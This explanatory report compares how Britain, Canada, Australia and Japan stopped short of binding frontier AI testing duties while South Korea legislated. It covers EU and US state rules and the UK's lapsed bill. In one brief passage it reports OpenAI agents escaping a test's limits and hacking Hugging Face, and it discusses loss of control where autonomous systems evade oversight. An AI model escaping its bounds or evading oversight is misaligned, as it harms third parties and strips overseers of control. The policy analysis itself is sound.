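# Why Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan stopped short of binding frontier AI testing duties while South Korea legislated

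## What a binding testing duty is, and where one exists

Between 2022 and 2024, Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan each considered a law requiring companies to assess or test their most advanced AI models. By December 2026, none of the four had a general duty of that kind. South Korea passed a law creating one in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. The difference needs explaining because the five countries are alike in many respects and had joined the same international statements on AI testing.

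"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make them. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, defines the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model drops out of the category as better ones arrive. Legislators usually want a firmer definition, and many use a compute threshold, which brings a model under a rule if its training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

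### What the testing involves

To test a model for dangerous capabilities, an evaluator picks a capability that could cause serious harm, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a company's network unaided, and divides it into scored tasks. The evaluator then runs the model on those tasks, usually with the software tools a real attacker would give it, and compares the results with what people can do on their own. Red-teaming is a related exercise in which testers act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

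Someone then has to decide what the test results mean. In its guidance for companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the UK government recommended that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place. Without a preset threshold, a company under commercial pressure can decide afterward that any result is acceptable.

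Governments want the tests to come before release because release is hard to undo. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it, but people may already have used it to do damage. Developers also cannot tell from a model's design what it will be able to do. The Bletchley signatories wrote that frontier capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

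*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Had Anthropic released Mythos to the general public, attackers could have used it to look for those vulnerabilities before anyone had patched them.

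Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe but not proof, because users may later find abilities that the testers missed. Partly for that reason, governments have asked for tests after deployment as well as before it.

### Four forms of duty

A binding testing duty is a legal obligation, backed by a penalty, to assess a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Guidance, codes and requests for cooperation that carry no penalty are soft law. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2026) is an example. It offers organisations practices for developing and using AI responsibly, but a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

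Binding duties come in four forms. Suppose a company has trained a model that might be able to write working malware.

- Under a disclosure duty, the company must publish how it tests for that ability, or what it found. It could test rather badly, provided it was honest about it.
- Under a self-assessment duty, the company must itself run the tests, judge the risk and reduce it. The state can punish it for skipping the work, but the company marks its own paper.
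- Under an access duty, the company must hand the model to a government evaluator, whose staff run their own malware tests. The company may still release the model, even after a bad result, unless some other rule stops it.
- Under a release condition, the company may not release the model until it has passed an assessment. Medicines work this way: a manufacturer cannot sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it.

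Every country comparison that follows uses these four forms as its scale. A law can combine several of them. They are ordered only roughly by severity, since a poorly staffed evaluator with a right of access may learn less than a company that faces a large fine for careless testing.

### How testing came to rest on promises

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. It placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, on the developers of the most powerful systems, but created no obligation that a court could enforce.

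On the second day, a smaller group made up of ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft agreed a statement on testing, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). They called for tests of potentially harmful capabilities before and after deployment, and the governments recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring that outside evaluations took place. That role covered only frontier models "developed within their countries", which included most Western frontier models for the United States but almost none for Australia. The statement also preserved governments' responsibility to protect their citizens where companies deploy frontier models, but it gave them no means of obtaining those models.

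Britain used the occasion to launch its AI Safety Institute. Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models, usually by agreement with the developer, and Britain's relied on agreement from the start. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister welcomed companies' commitments to let the institute test their frontier models before deployment. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers concerned had yet to provide access.

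The second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, produced the most detailed promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as the UK government announced in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The full text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reads much like a draft statute. The companies promised to assess their models' risks before deployment, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining these measures before the next summit, in France. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

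So the commitments contain voluntary versions of disclosure, self-assessment and even a release condition. But each company writes its own thresholds, runs the assessment and decides whether it has passed. Access for governments is the weakest part. Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the governments with a named role are "home governments", those of the countries where the companies are headquartered. Of the sixteen companies that signed that day, Cohere is Canadian, Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and none is Japanese or Australian. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company.

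Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said in the UK government's announcement that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Developers' published frameworks seem to support his view. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored those of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. A company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting every leading practice already in use among its peers, but no one could require it to do so.

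### The duties other governments have imposed

The European Union has gone furthest in turning these ideas into law. Its AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says this threshold is under review. *Article 55* of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

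This is a fairly open-ended self-assessment duty. Article 55 doesn't specify how many tests a provider must run or how long before release they must be complete. The detail is in a code of practice, which companies can choose whether to sign. A provider that neither signs the code nor follows a recognised European standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. CSIS explains that signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the provider cannot find suitable experts.

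The EU also has an access duty, which applies on request. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand access to the model, including its source code. This power has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations in Article 55. Shortly before that date, the Commission adopted detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which let that access extend to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging through which the provider could watch the evaluators.

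*Article 101*, again in the European Commission's text, allows fines for failure to give access, among other grounds. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

The EU does not have a release condition, which would require a provider to wait until an assessor had cleared its model. Under *Article 93*, from the same European Commission series, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The 2026 regulation adds urgent interim measures, which can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if the Commission finds on first examination that the provider has infringed the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. Despite these strong powers, a provider is free to release a model until the Commission acts. This matters most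 when the model has a capability that nobody outside the company knows about yet.

American states have adopted weaker duties. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its frontier models, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The law also requires transparency reports and the reporting of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. BillTrack50 lists a maximum civil penalty of $1 million.

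The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called the statute a disclosure law in the title of *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), which seems fair because the developer chooses which tests to promise. The label is arguable, though, because the developer must implement its framework as well as publish it, so skipping promised tests would be a breach. CSIS also counts risk assessment among the obligations common to all the frameworks it compared. The law reaches fewer models than the EU's because its heavier duties apply only where training used more than 10^26 operations and the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. The counts are estimates because many developers do not publish the figure.

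New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS reports that an early version would have required third-party evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's bill also gained such a requirement in July 2025, but the final text omitted it. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 it is not yet in force.

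Illinois kept the independent audits that California and New York had dropped. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the annual audits as the notable departure from the other two states' laws. They start on 1 January 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The bill's text, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), defines catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Large developers must publish a framework, issue a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

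SB 315 is best read as a disclosure duty with outside verification and some elements of self-assessment. The auditor is a private firm, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this a compliance audit, which checks whether the developer is meeting its obligations. The audit is not an access duty, because no public official gets to test the model.

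After Mythos, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett described a possible executive order under which models with significant security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". CSIS reports that the order issued in June 2026 instead set up a voluntary scheme for access before deployment. None of the European or American laws described here requires a company to pass a test before it releases a model.

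### Five middle powers

A middle power is a state with significant economic and diplomatic influence that hosts few or no frontier developers and cannot set the terms for the United States or China. Testing is awkward for such a state to regulate because its citizens use the models and bear the risks, while most of the companies, and the governments that can most easily control them, are in other countries.

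The Bletchley testing statement is a reasonable basis for choosing which middle powers to compare. Of the ten countries that joined it, one was the United States, three (France, Germany and Italy) come under the EU AI Act, and Singapore has kept to voluntary frameworks. In the other five (Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea), the government or governing party proposed a binding duty of some kind. All five also joined the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) and now have a safety institute. Shared diplomatic commitments therefore cannot explain why only South Korea legislated.

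South Korea had more home-grown companies among the original Seoul signatories than Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan combined, yet it alone passed a law. Five cases are too few to prove much, but this counts against the idea that a domestic AI industry is enough to block regulation.

The table places each country on the scale according to the form its proposal most resembled. Britain's entry is the least certain because the government never introduced a bill.

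| Country | Form of duty once proposed | Form in force, December 2026 | Body that tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Access duty, in outline only: a promise to give companies' voluntary testing agreements legal force | None | The UK institute (AI Security Institute, formerly AI Safety Institute) |
| Canada | Self-assessment duty | None | The Canadian institute |
| Australia | Self-assessment duty | None; voluntary guidance | The Australian institute |
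| Japan | Self-assessment duty, with reports to the government | None; a 2025 law asks for cooperation and carries no penalty | The Japanese institute |
| South Korea | Self-assessment duty | Self-assessment duty, above a compute threshold | The Korean institute |

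## Britain: a promised law that was not introduced

Of the four countries that stopped short, only Britain had ministers who proposed an access duty, and they had the votes to pass one. Labour won the July 2024 general election with more than 400 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. Its manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. Twenty-nine months later, under its second prime minister, the government had not introduced a bill to do this.

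### What Labour promised

The outgoing Conservative government had left AI to existing regulators and relied on developers to volunteer their models for testing by the UK institute. It accepted that legislation would come eventually but wanted to understand the risks better first. Some MPs were uneasy about waiting. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons science committee, said before the election that the next government should "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed, Computer Weekly reported.

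In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that Labour would replace the voluntary code with a statutory one and require companies to release their test data. The test-data requirement is closest to a disclosure duty. Labour's later manifesto went less far, leaving open what the binding regulation would require.

The first chance to act was the King's Speech of 17 July 2024. The monarch reads this speech at the opening of a parliamentary session, but the government writes it to set out the laws it intends to pass. In it, the government repeated its promise, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

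In November 2024 Kyle, by then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to give the companies' voluntary testing agreements legal force. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, still cites the pledge in its briefing for British politicians. Around the turn of 2025 the government replied to the science committee's report on AI governance. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to publish a consultation "shortly", according to the Society for Computers and Law's news item *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

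The same reply contained a promise to put the UK institute on a statutory footing, with the stated aim of strengthening its "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. A statutory footing would stop a minister from abolishing the institute by administrative decision alone, and might make it more independent. To give the institute a right to examine companies' models, Parliament would have to place a separate obligation on the companies.

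The bill ministers had in mind apparently did include such an obligation. The Guardian described it in June 2025 as a short, narrowly drafted bill about large language models, which would have required companies to hand their models to the UK institute for testing. Britain already had the evaluators and some working agreements with developers, so a short bill could have been enough to make access for testing a legal duty.

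Ministers never published a draft, so it is unclear when the institute could have tested models, what the penalty for refusing access would have been, and whether the government could have done anything if the institute found a dangerous capability. These details determine how strong an access duty is. For example, a right to test a model a week before release is much less useful than a right to test it during development.

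### Two delays in 2025

The first delay became public in February 2025. The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas and now did not expect it to reach Parliament before the summer. The government reportedly delayed the bill because it wanted to align itself with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

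The second delay came in June 2025, with a different explanation. The Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, and that he would introduce it in the next parliamentary session, which pushed it back by at least another year.

Copyright was the most bitterly contested part of British AI policy at the time. The government had proposed letting developers train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, and the House of Lords had spent weeks sending an unrelated data bill back to the Commons in protest. By combining copyright and model testing in one bill, ministers made a fairly simple testing duty wait for a settlement between the music, publishing and technology industries. A government that regarded testing as urgent would have had good reason to keep it separate, though there was a reasonable case for combining the two,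 since one large bill takes less parliamentary time than two and peers were demanding action on copyright.

The delay looks like regulatory chill if ministers held back because of what Washington or the companies might do, but it could be a principled choice on the merits if they wanted to write a better bill. The evidence for the first explanation comes from unnamed sources, while the second was the minister's stated plan. However, politicians do not usually admit to fearing another government. The second delay also came only a few months after the first, so the earlier motive may well have still applied when the later justification was given.

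People outside government continued to treat the bill as real. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, described a bill being drafted to address public-safety concerns about frontier AI while supporting the government's growth agenda. The paper broadly supported Britain's sector-by-sector approach, in which each existing regulator handles AI in its own field. But it warned that many of those regulators lacked resources, powers and technical expertise, and that emerging risks to public safety might need a more centralised approach. No sector regulator is the obvious one to oversee a general-purpose model, which may be used for tasks as different as giving medical advice and writing malware.

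### The work that lapsed in 2026

The next King's Speech, in May 2026, opened the session in which Kyle's comprehensive bill was due, but it included no AI bill. Kyle had stepped down as technology secretary in September 2025.

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that the government had begun work on compulsory testing before release late in Keir Starmer's premiership, and that the work lapsed when his successor, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. Compulsory testing could mean a self-assessment duty, an access duty or a release condition, and ministers had not put any version to Parliament when the work stopped.

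This lapse fits neither of the 2025 explanations very well. The reorganisation of departments can explain only part of it. Such changes are disruptive, and policy work with no bill attached is easily lost, but AI gained status from this one. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attended Cabinet and worked from the Cabinet Office at the centre of government. He or Burnham could have moved the work along with the officials if they had wanted to continue it.

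The government was under considerable pressure to legislate. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who had succeeded Clark as chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

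Ten days later a second committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, called for a new AI law and an oversight body with enforcement powers, covering the whole supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), lists evaluation and testing by regulators before AI reaches the market among the problems with existing protections. The committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, so the demand for a law no longer came only from people worried about catastrophe.

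Narayan committed himself to very little in his replies. On 23 September he wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee. He denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

At Labour's conference, Narayan argued against a bill. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the legal position.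 Developers may train on material they own or license, and those who copy without permission generally risk a civil claim from the owner, which is different from a ban.

Even if Narayan had the law right, the argument would not help him much. The 2024 plan was about models used in Britain, wherever they were trained, and copyright law does little about those trained abroad. Breese gives the example of Getty Images, which sued the developer Stability AI in the English courts over an image generator. Getty had to drop its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A foreign developer can therefore train a model abroad, offer it to British users and face neither Narayan's supposed ban nor a testing duty.

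### The clause on AI agents

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules under which operators of essential services must protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore using the bill and the wider regime against AI risks as well, including loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight. The government also wanted a way to identify and report near misses, in which an AI agent does something dangerous but causes no serious harm.

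Narayan (2026) set out the reasoning in a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but these achieved little until 1833, when it created a factory inspectorate of four. He concluded that expert institutions matter as much as new laws. He pointed to the UK institute's more than one hundred technical experts and said, "We will legislate wherever necessary".

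The comparison is awkward for a government without a testing law, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave its four inspectors a legal right to enter the mills. The UK institute has far more inspectors, but it can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Narayan also asked developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, which is in substance a release condition but without legal force.

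Ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October. It is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow.

Secondary legislation consists of detailed rules that ministers make under a power in an Act. Parliament can usually approve or reject these rules but cannot amend them. Governments like this arrangement for technical subjects because they can update the rules without a new Act. It also means that even after Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into an Act, regulations would have to settle most of the clause's details, such as what counts as an AI incident and how quickly a company must report one.

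Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their platforms. But in its factsheet on agentic AI resilience, the government calls the clause narrow.

Both could be right, because one may describe the power's subject and the other its geographic reach. A power limited to cyber incidents involving AI could still apply to a company in San Francisco. Without that reach it would be nearly useless, since most of the companies whose agents might attack a British hospital are American or Chinese. The phrase "anywhere in the world" is therefore less alarming than it sounds, and the EU's AI Act likewise covers foreign providers that put their models on the European market.

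Smith's point about discretion is more serious. If officials may test a developer's platform, the clause contains the beginnings of an access duty, and ministers could create by regulation part of what they had failed to introduce as a bill. The effect would depend heavily on when officials could use the power. If they could examine a model only after an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's booking system, they might prevent a second attack but not the first. The 2024 plan was for the UK institute to look for dangerous abilities before anyone was harmed, which even a strict duty to report incidents doesn't require.

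### What the Commons committee found missing

Byrne's committee opened an inquiry in the week the government announced its plans. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry began on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to their evidence, and the UK institute and senior officials appeared last. The committee said it would judge the protections proposed for the cyber bill against what it heard.

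The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The report identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. Seven of the committee's eleven members were Labour MPs, so ministers could not easily dismiss the findings as opposition criticism.

The finding closest to the lost bill was the "lack of statutory powers for model access". The committee praised the UK institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation had made its work possible. Such cooperation, it wrote, does not guarantee three things:

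- Access to new models before release. A developer can decline, or offer a model so late that there is little time to test it.
- Disclosure of incidents. The institute may have no idea that a model has misbehaved inside the company that built it.
- Action when the institute and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. At present the company's view prevails, because it decides whether to release.

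An access duty would deal with the first of these and might help a little with the second. It would do nothing about the third, so the committee listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as a separate gap. It also found no requirement for safety evidence before release, no independent verification of companies' safety claims and insufficient controls on how developers use a model internally before release. These findings go well beyond what Labour had planned in 2024. For example, the committee called for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, whereas a testing duty limited to access would let a developer publish a dangerous model's weights as soon as the institute had finished testing it.

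A month after ministers tabled the disputed October clause, the committee still listed model access and mandatory incident reporting as gaps. It may have been describing only the law already in force. But the committee had undertaken to assess the cyber bill, and its list would probably have been different if it had thought the clause would soon create a general power to test models.

The committee thought one statute would not be enough and suggested that Britain might need five approaches at once: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of these for domestic law because, unlike a duty to carry out particular tests, it would make developers responsible for the result and leave them to work out what testing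 that requires.

The committee recommended legislation even though it acknowledged that American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the advanced models, and that models with open weights are hard to control after release. Part of its case was economic. Using OECD estimates, it said AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, and argued that Britain would realise the benefits fully only if people and businesses trusted the technology. On this view a safety law supports growth, whereas ministers, according to the reports of February 2025, worried that it would drive companies away. The £38 billion estimate doesn't show how much of the gain depends on regulation.

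### The refusal of December 2026

For a few days at the end of November, the government seemed to be moving towards the committee's position. On 30 November, Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham read from a letter the UK institute had sent him the day before. The institute believed, though it remained highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

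Burnham then set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. He said independent verification meant that outside experts should be able to check whether developers were managing the risks effectively, perhaps by working inside the companies. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, and that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed.

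But he presented the principles as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) likewise called on nations to come together and did not announce a bill. Khan (2026) objected that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* the next day.

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, removed most of the remaining doubt on *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*, where Kyle had promised a statutory code almost three years earlier. Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models and warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

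Reynolds's wording was a little looser than the headlines. As quoted in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), he said it would be counterproductive to take "a regulatory, a legal step in that regard" that led Britain to lose "access to the frontier models". Faisal took this as a response to calls for a law to slow AI development, a much more drastic measure than a testing duty. A minister could sensibly oppose such a law while supporting a testing duty. However, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he had also rejected mandatory outside testing before public release, so he does seem to have ruled out both.

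Reynolds gave three reasons. The first was that Britain, which depends on American models, could lose access to them. Second, he argued that no single country could solve the problem by passing a law, because the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a lag, from China. Third, he said Britain relies on sector-based oversight, the Conservative position that Labour had campaigned to go beyond.

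Only the first reason concerns what outsiders would do to Britain, and a television interview can't establish whether companies really would withhold their models. The other two concern whether a British law would work or is needed, and a minister could believe them without fearing anyone's reaction. It is therefore hard to tell from the interview whether the government held back out of fear of how outsiders would react or on principle. But all three reasons could have been given in July 2024, when Labour promised the law. Frontier models already came mostly from the United States, and Britain already had its sector regulators.

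### Retreat, postponement or partial return?

Until the spring of 2026, it was fair to call the bill postponed. In February 2025 ministers expected it to reach Parliament in the summer at the earliest, and in June 2025 Kyle moved it to the next session. Both times, ministers gave a rough date and still intended to legislate. After the King's Speech of May 2026, the bill no longer had a date. Reynolds then largely abandoned the intention to legislate, for reasons that a British minister can repeat every year as long as other countries build the frontier models.

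The delay can still be called a postponement because ministers have left room for a law. Narayan has not withdrawn his statement that the full range of interventions is under consideration. Reynolds objected to Britain acting alone, which does not rule out a testing duty that several countries adopt together, and Burnham's principle of independent verification could become the basis for such a duty. Governments have also reversed their positions on AI quickly after an incident. But Britain would not control the timetable of a law that waits for international agreement, and Labour's original promise did not depend on other countries.

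The October clause is a "partial return" in that the government is again willing to make binding rules for AI developers, including foreign ones, which is a real change from 2025. But the rules it has described concern learning from incidents. If the regulations also give the UK institute a right to test models before an incident occurs, Britain will have indirectly recovered much of the 2024 plan. Until then, "retreat" is the most accurate word for what happened to the testing duty, although for most of the period ministers drifted into it. Between the manifesto and Reynolds's interview, they postponed the bill twice, left it out of a King's Speech and let the later work lapse in a reorganisation, without announcing at any of those points that they had decided against it.

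## Canada, Australia and Japan: three proposals that did not become law

Britain's ministers never published a draft of their bill, but Canada, Australia and Japan all produced texts that spelled out what a developer would have to do. This makes it easier to see what each of the three gave up. The texts had very different standing. Canada's was a set of government amendments to a bill already in Parliament, Australia's was a consultation paper, and Japan's was an outline by a team in the ruling party.

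### Canada: the bill that lapsed

The Canadian government tabled Bill C-27 in June 2022. Most of the bill concerned privacy, but its third part was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA. The original AIDA covered "high-impact" systems, which the government would define later by regulation. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, an omission that began to look serious after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

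In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, gave the Commons committee studying the bill the full text of the government's amendments, the law firm Fasken (2023) reported. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published the amendments with a guide to their purpose. They listed seven classes of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing, and created separate duties for general-purpose systems, which are designed for use in many fields, including some their developers had not thought of. The amendments set no compute threshold, so these duties would have applied to a start-up's modest chatbot as well as to a frontier model.

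A new section 7 set out what a company had to do before it first made a general-purpose system available. Among other things, it had to:

- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use
- adopt measures to reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and test whether those measures worked
- include whatever features for human oversight the regulations prescribed
- write a plain-language description of what the system could and could not do, and of its risks
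- have a qualified third party assess whether the company had complied.

This was a self-assessment duty with an outside check. The company in the earlier example, whose model might be able to write malware, would have had to recognise that users might ask for malware, train the model to refuse, test the refusals, and show its work to an assessor. But the text required tests only of the safeguards. The company did not have to measure how capable the model was once somebody had got past them, which is usually what a frontier evaluator most wants to know, though a careful impact assessment would probably have needed that information anyway. The guide's example of a risk from general-purpose systems was disinformation made with undetectable synthetic content, which suggests that officials weren't thinking mainly about weapons or cyberattacks.

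Section 7 came close to being a release condition, because a company could not have lawfully launched its system until the outside assessment had taken place. However, neither the assessor nor the government would have had a right to approve the launch. A company that launched after a bad assessment would have been in breach of the other requirements, and the government would have had to catch it afterward.

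The duties continued after release. A company running a general-purpose system had to investigate if it had reasonable grounds to suspect that the system had caused serious harm or that its safeguards against such harm were failing. If the suspicion proved correct, the company had to shut the system down until it had fixed the problem, and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner. A change that created new risks would have made the system legally "distinct", so it would have had to go through section 7 again. That rule would have mattered a great deal for frontier models, which developers update every few months.

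Under the amendments, the Commissioner could also audit a company, enter its premises and test its models if the Commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to. The minister could order a company to withdraw a system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm. The bill already provided for fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater, for breaches of AIDA's main requirements.

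On paper, Canada's proposal was the most complete regime that any of the four countries considered, but it had two weaknesses. Section 7 repeatedly required companies to act "in accordance with the regulations", and the government expected to need about two years after the bill passed to write them. Until then, nobody could have said how thorough an impact assessment had to be. The Commissioner would also have sat inside the department responsible for promoting the AI industry. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledged that critics saw this as a conflict of interest. The amendments moved investigative powers from the minister to the Commissioner, but left the Commissioner in the department.

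In his covering letter to the committee, Champagne called it "pivotal that we pass AIDA now" and warned that otherwise AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada "for many more years". He also argued that uncertainty about the rules would make Canada unattractive to investors. British ministers, by contrast, reportedly worried in 2025 that a law would put companies off.

The committee spent much of 2024 on the privacy part of the bill and had not reached AIDA by the end of the year. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request. This ended the session, and all bills that had not passed lapsed. The House of Commons could have voted to bring the bill back at the stage it had reached, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election in March before members had returned. AIDA therefore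 lapsed without being voted down and without any minister having to explain why it should be dropped.

In June 2025, Evan Solomon, whom Carney had appointed as Canada's first minister for AI, said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that he wanted to make sure the economy benefited from AI. He did not intend to bring AIDA back as it stood. He still wanted to protect people's data and privacy, but thought it would be hard for Canada to constrain the technology when neither the United States nor China wanted to.

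### What Canada proposes for chatbots

The closest thing Canada now has to a replacement is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. Its most prominent measure is a temporary ban on social media accounts for children under 16. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it would also require AI chatbot services to intervene when a user is in crisis and to stop their chatbots from posing as human. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes a broader requirement for these services to identify risks of harm and adopt measures against them.

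A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, would enforce these provisions. DLA Piper described its powers to investigate and enforce as substantial. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) notes that the Commission would also support victims of online harm.

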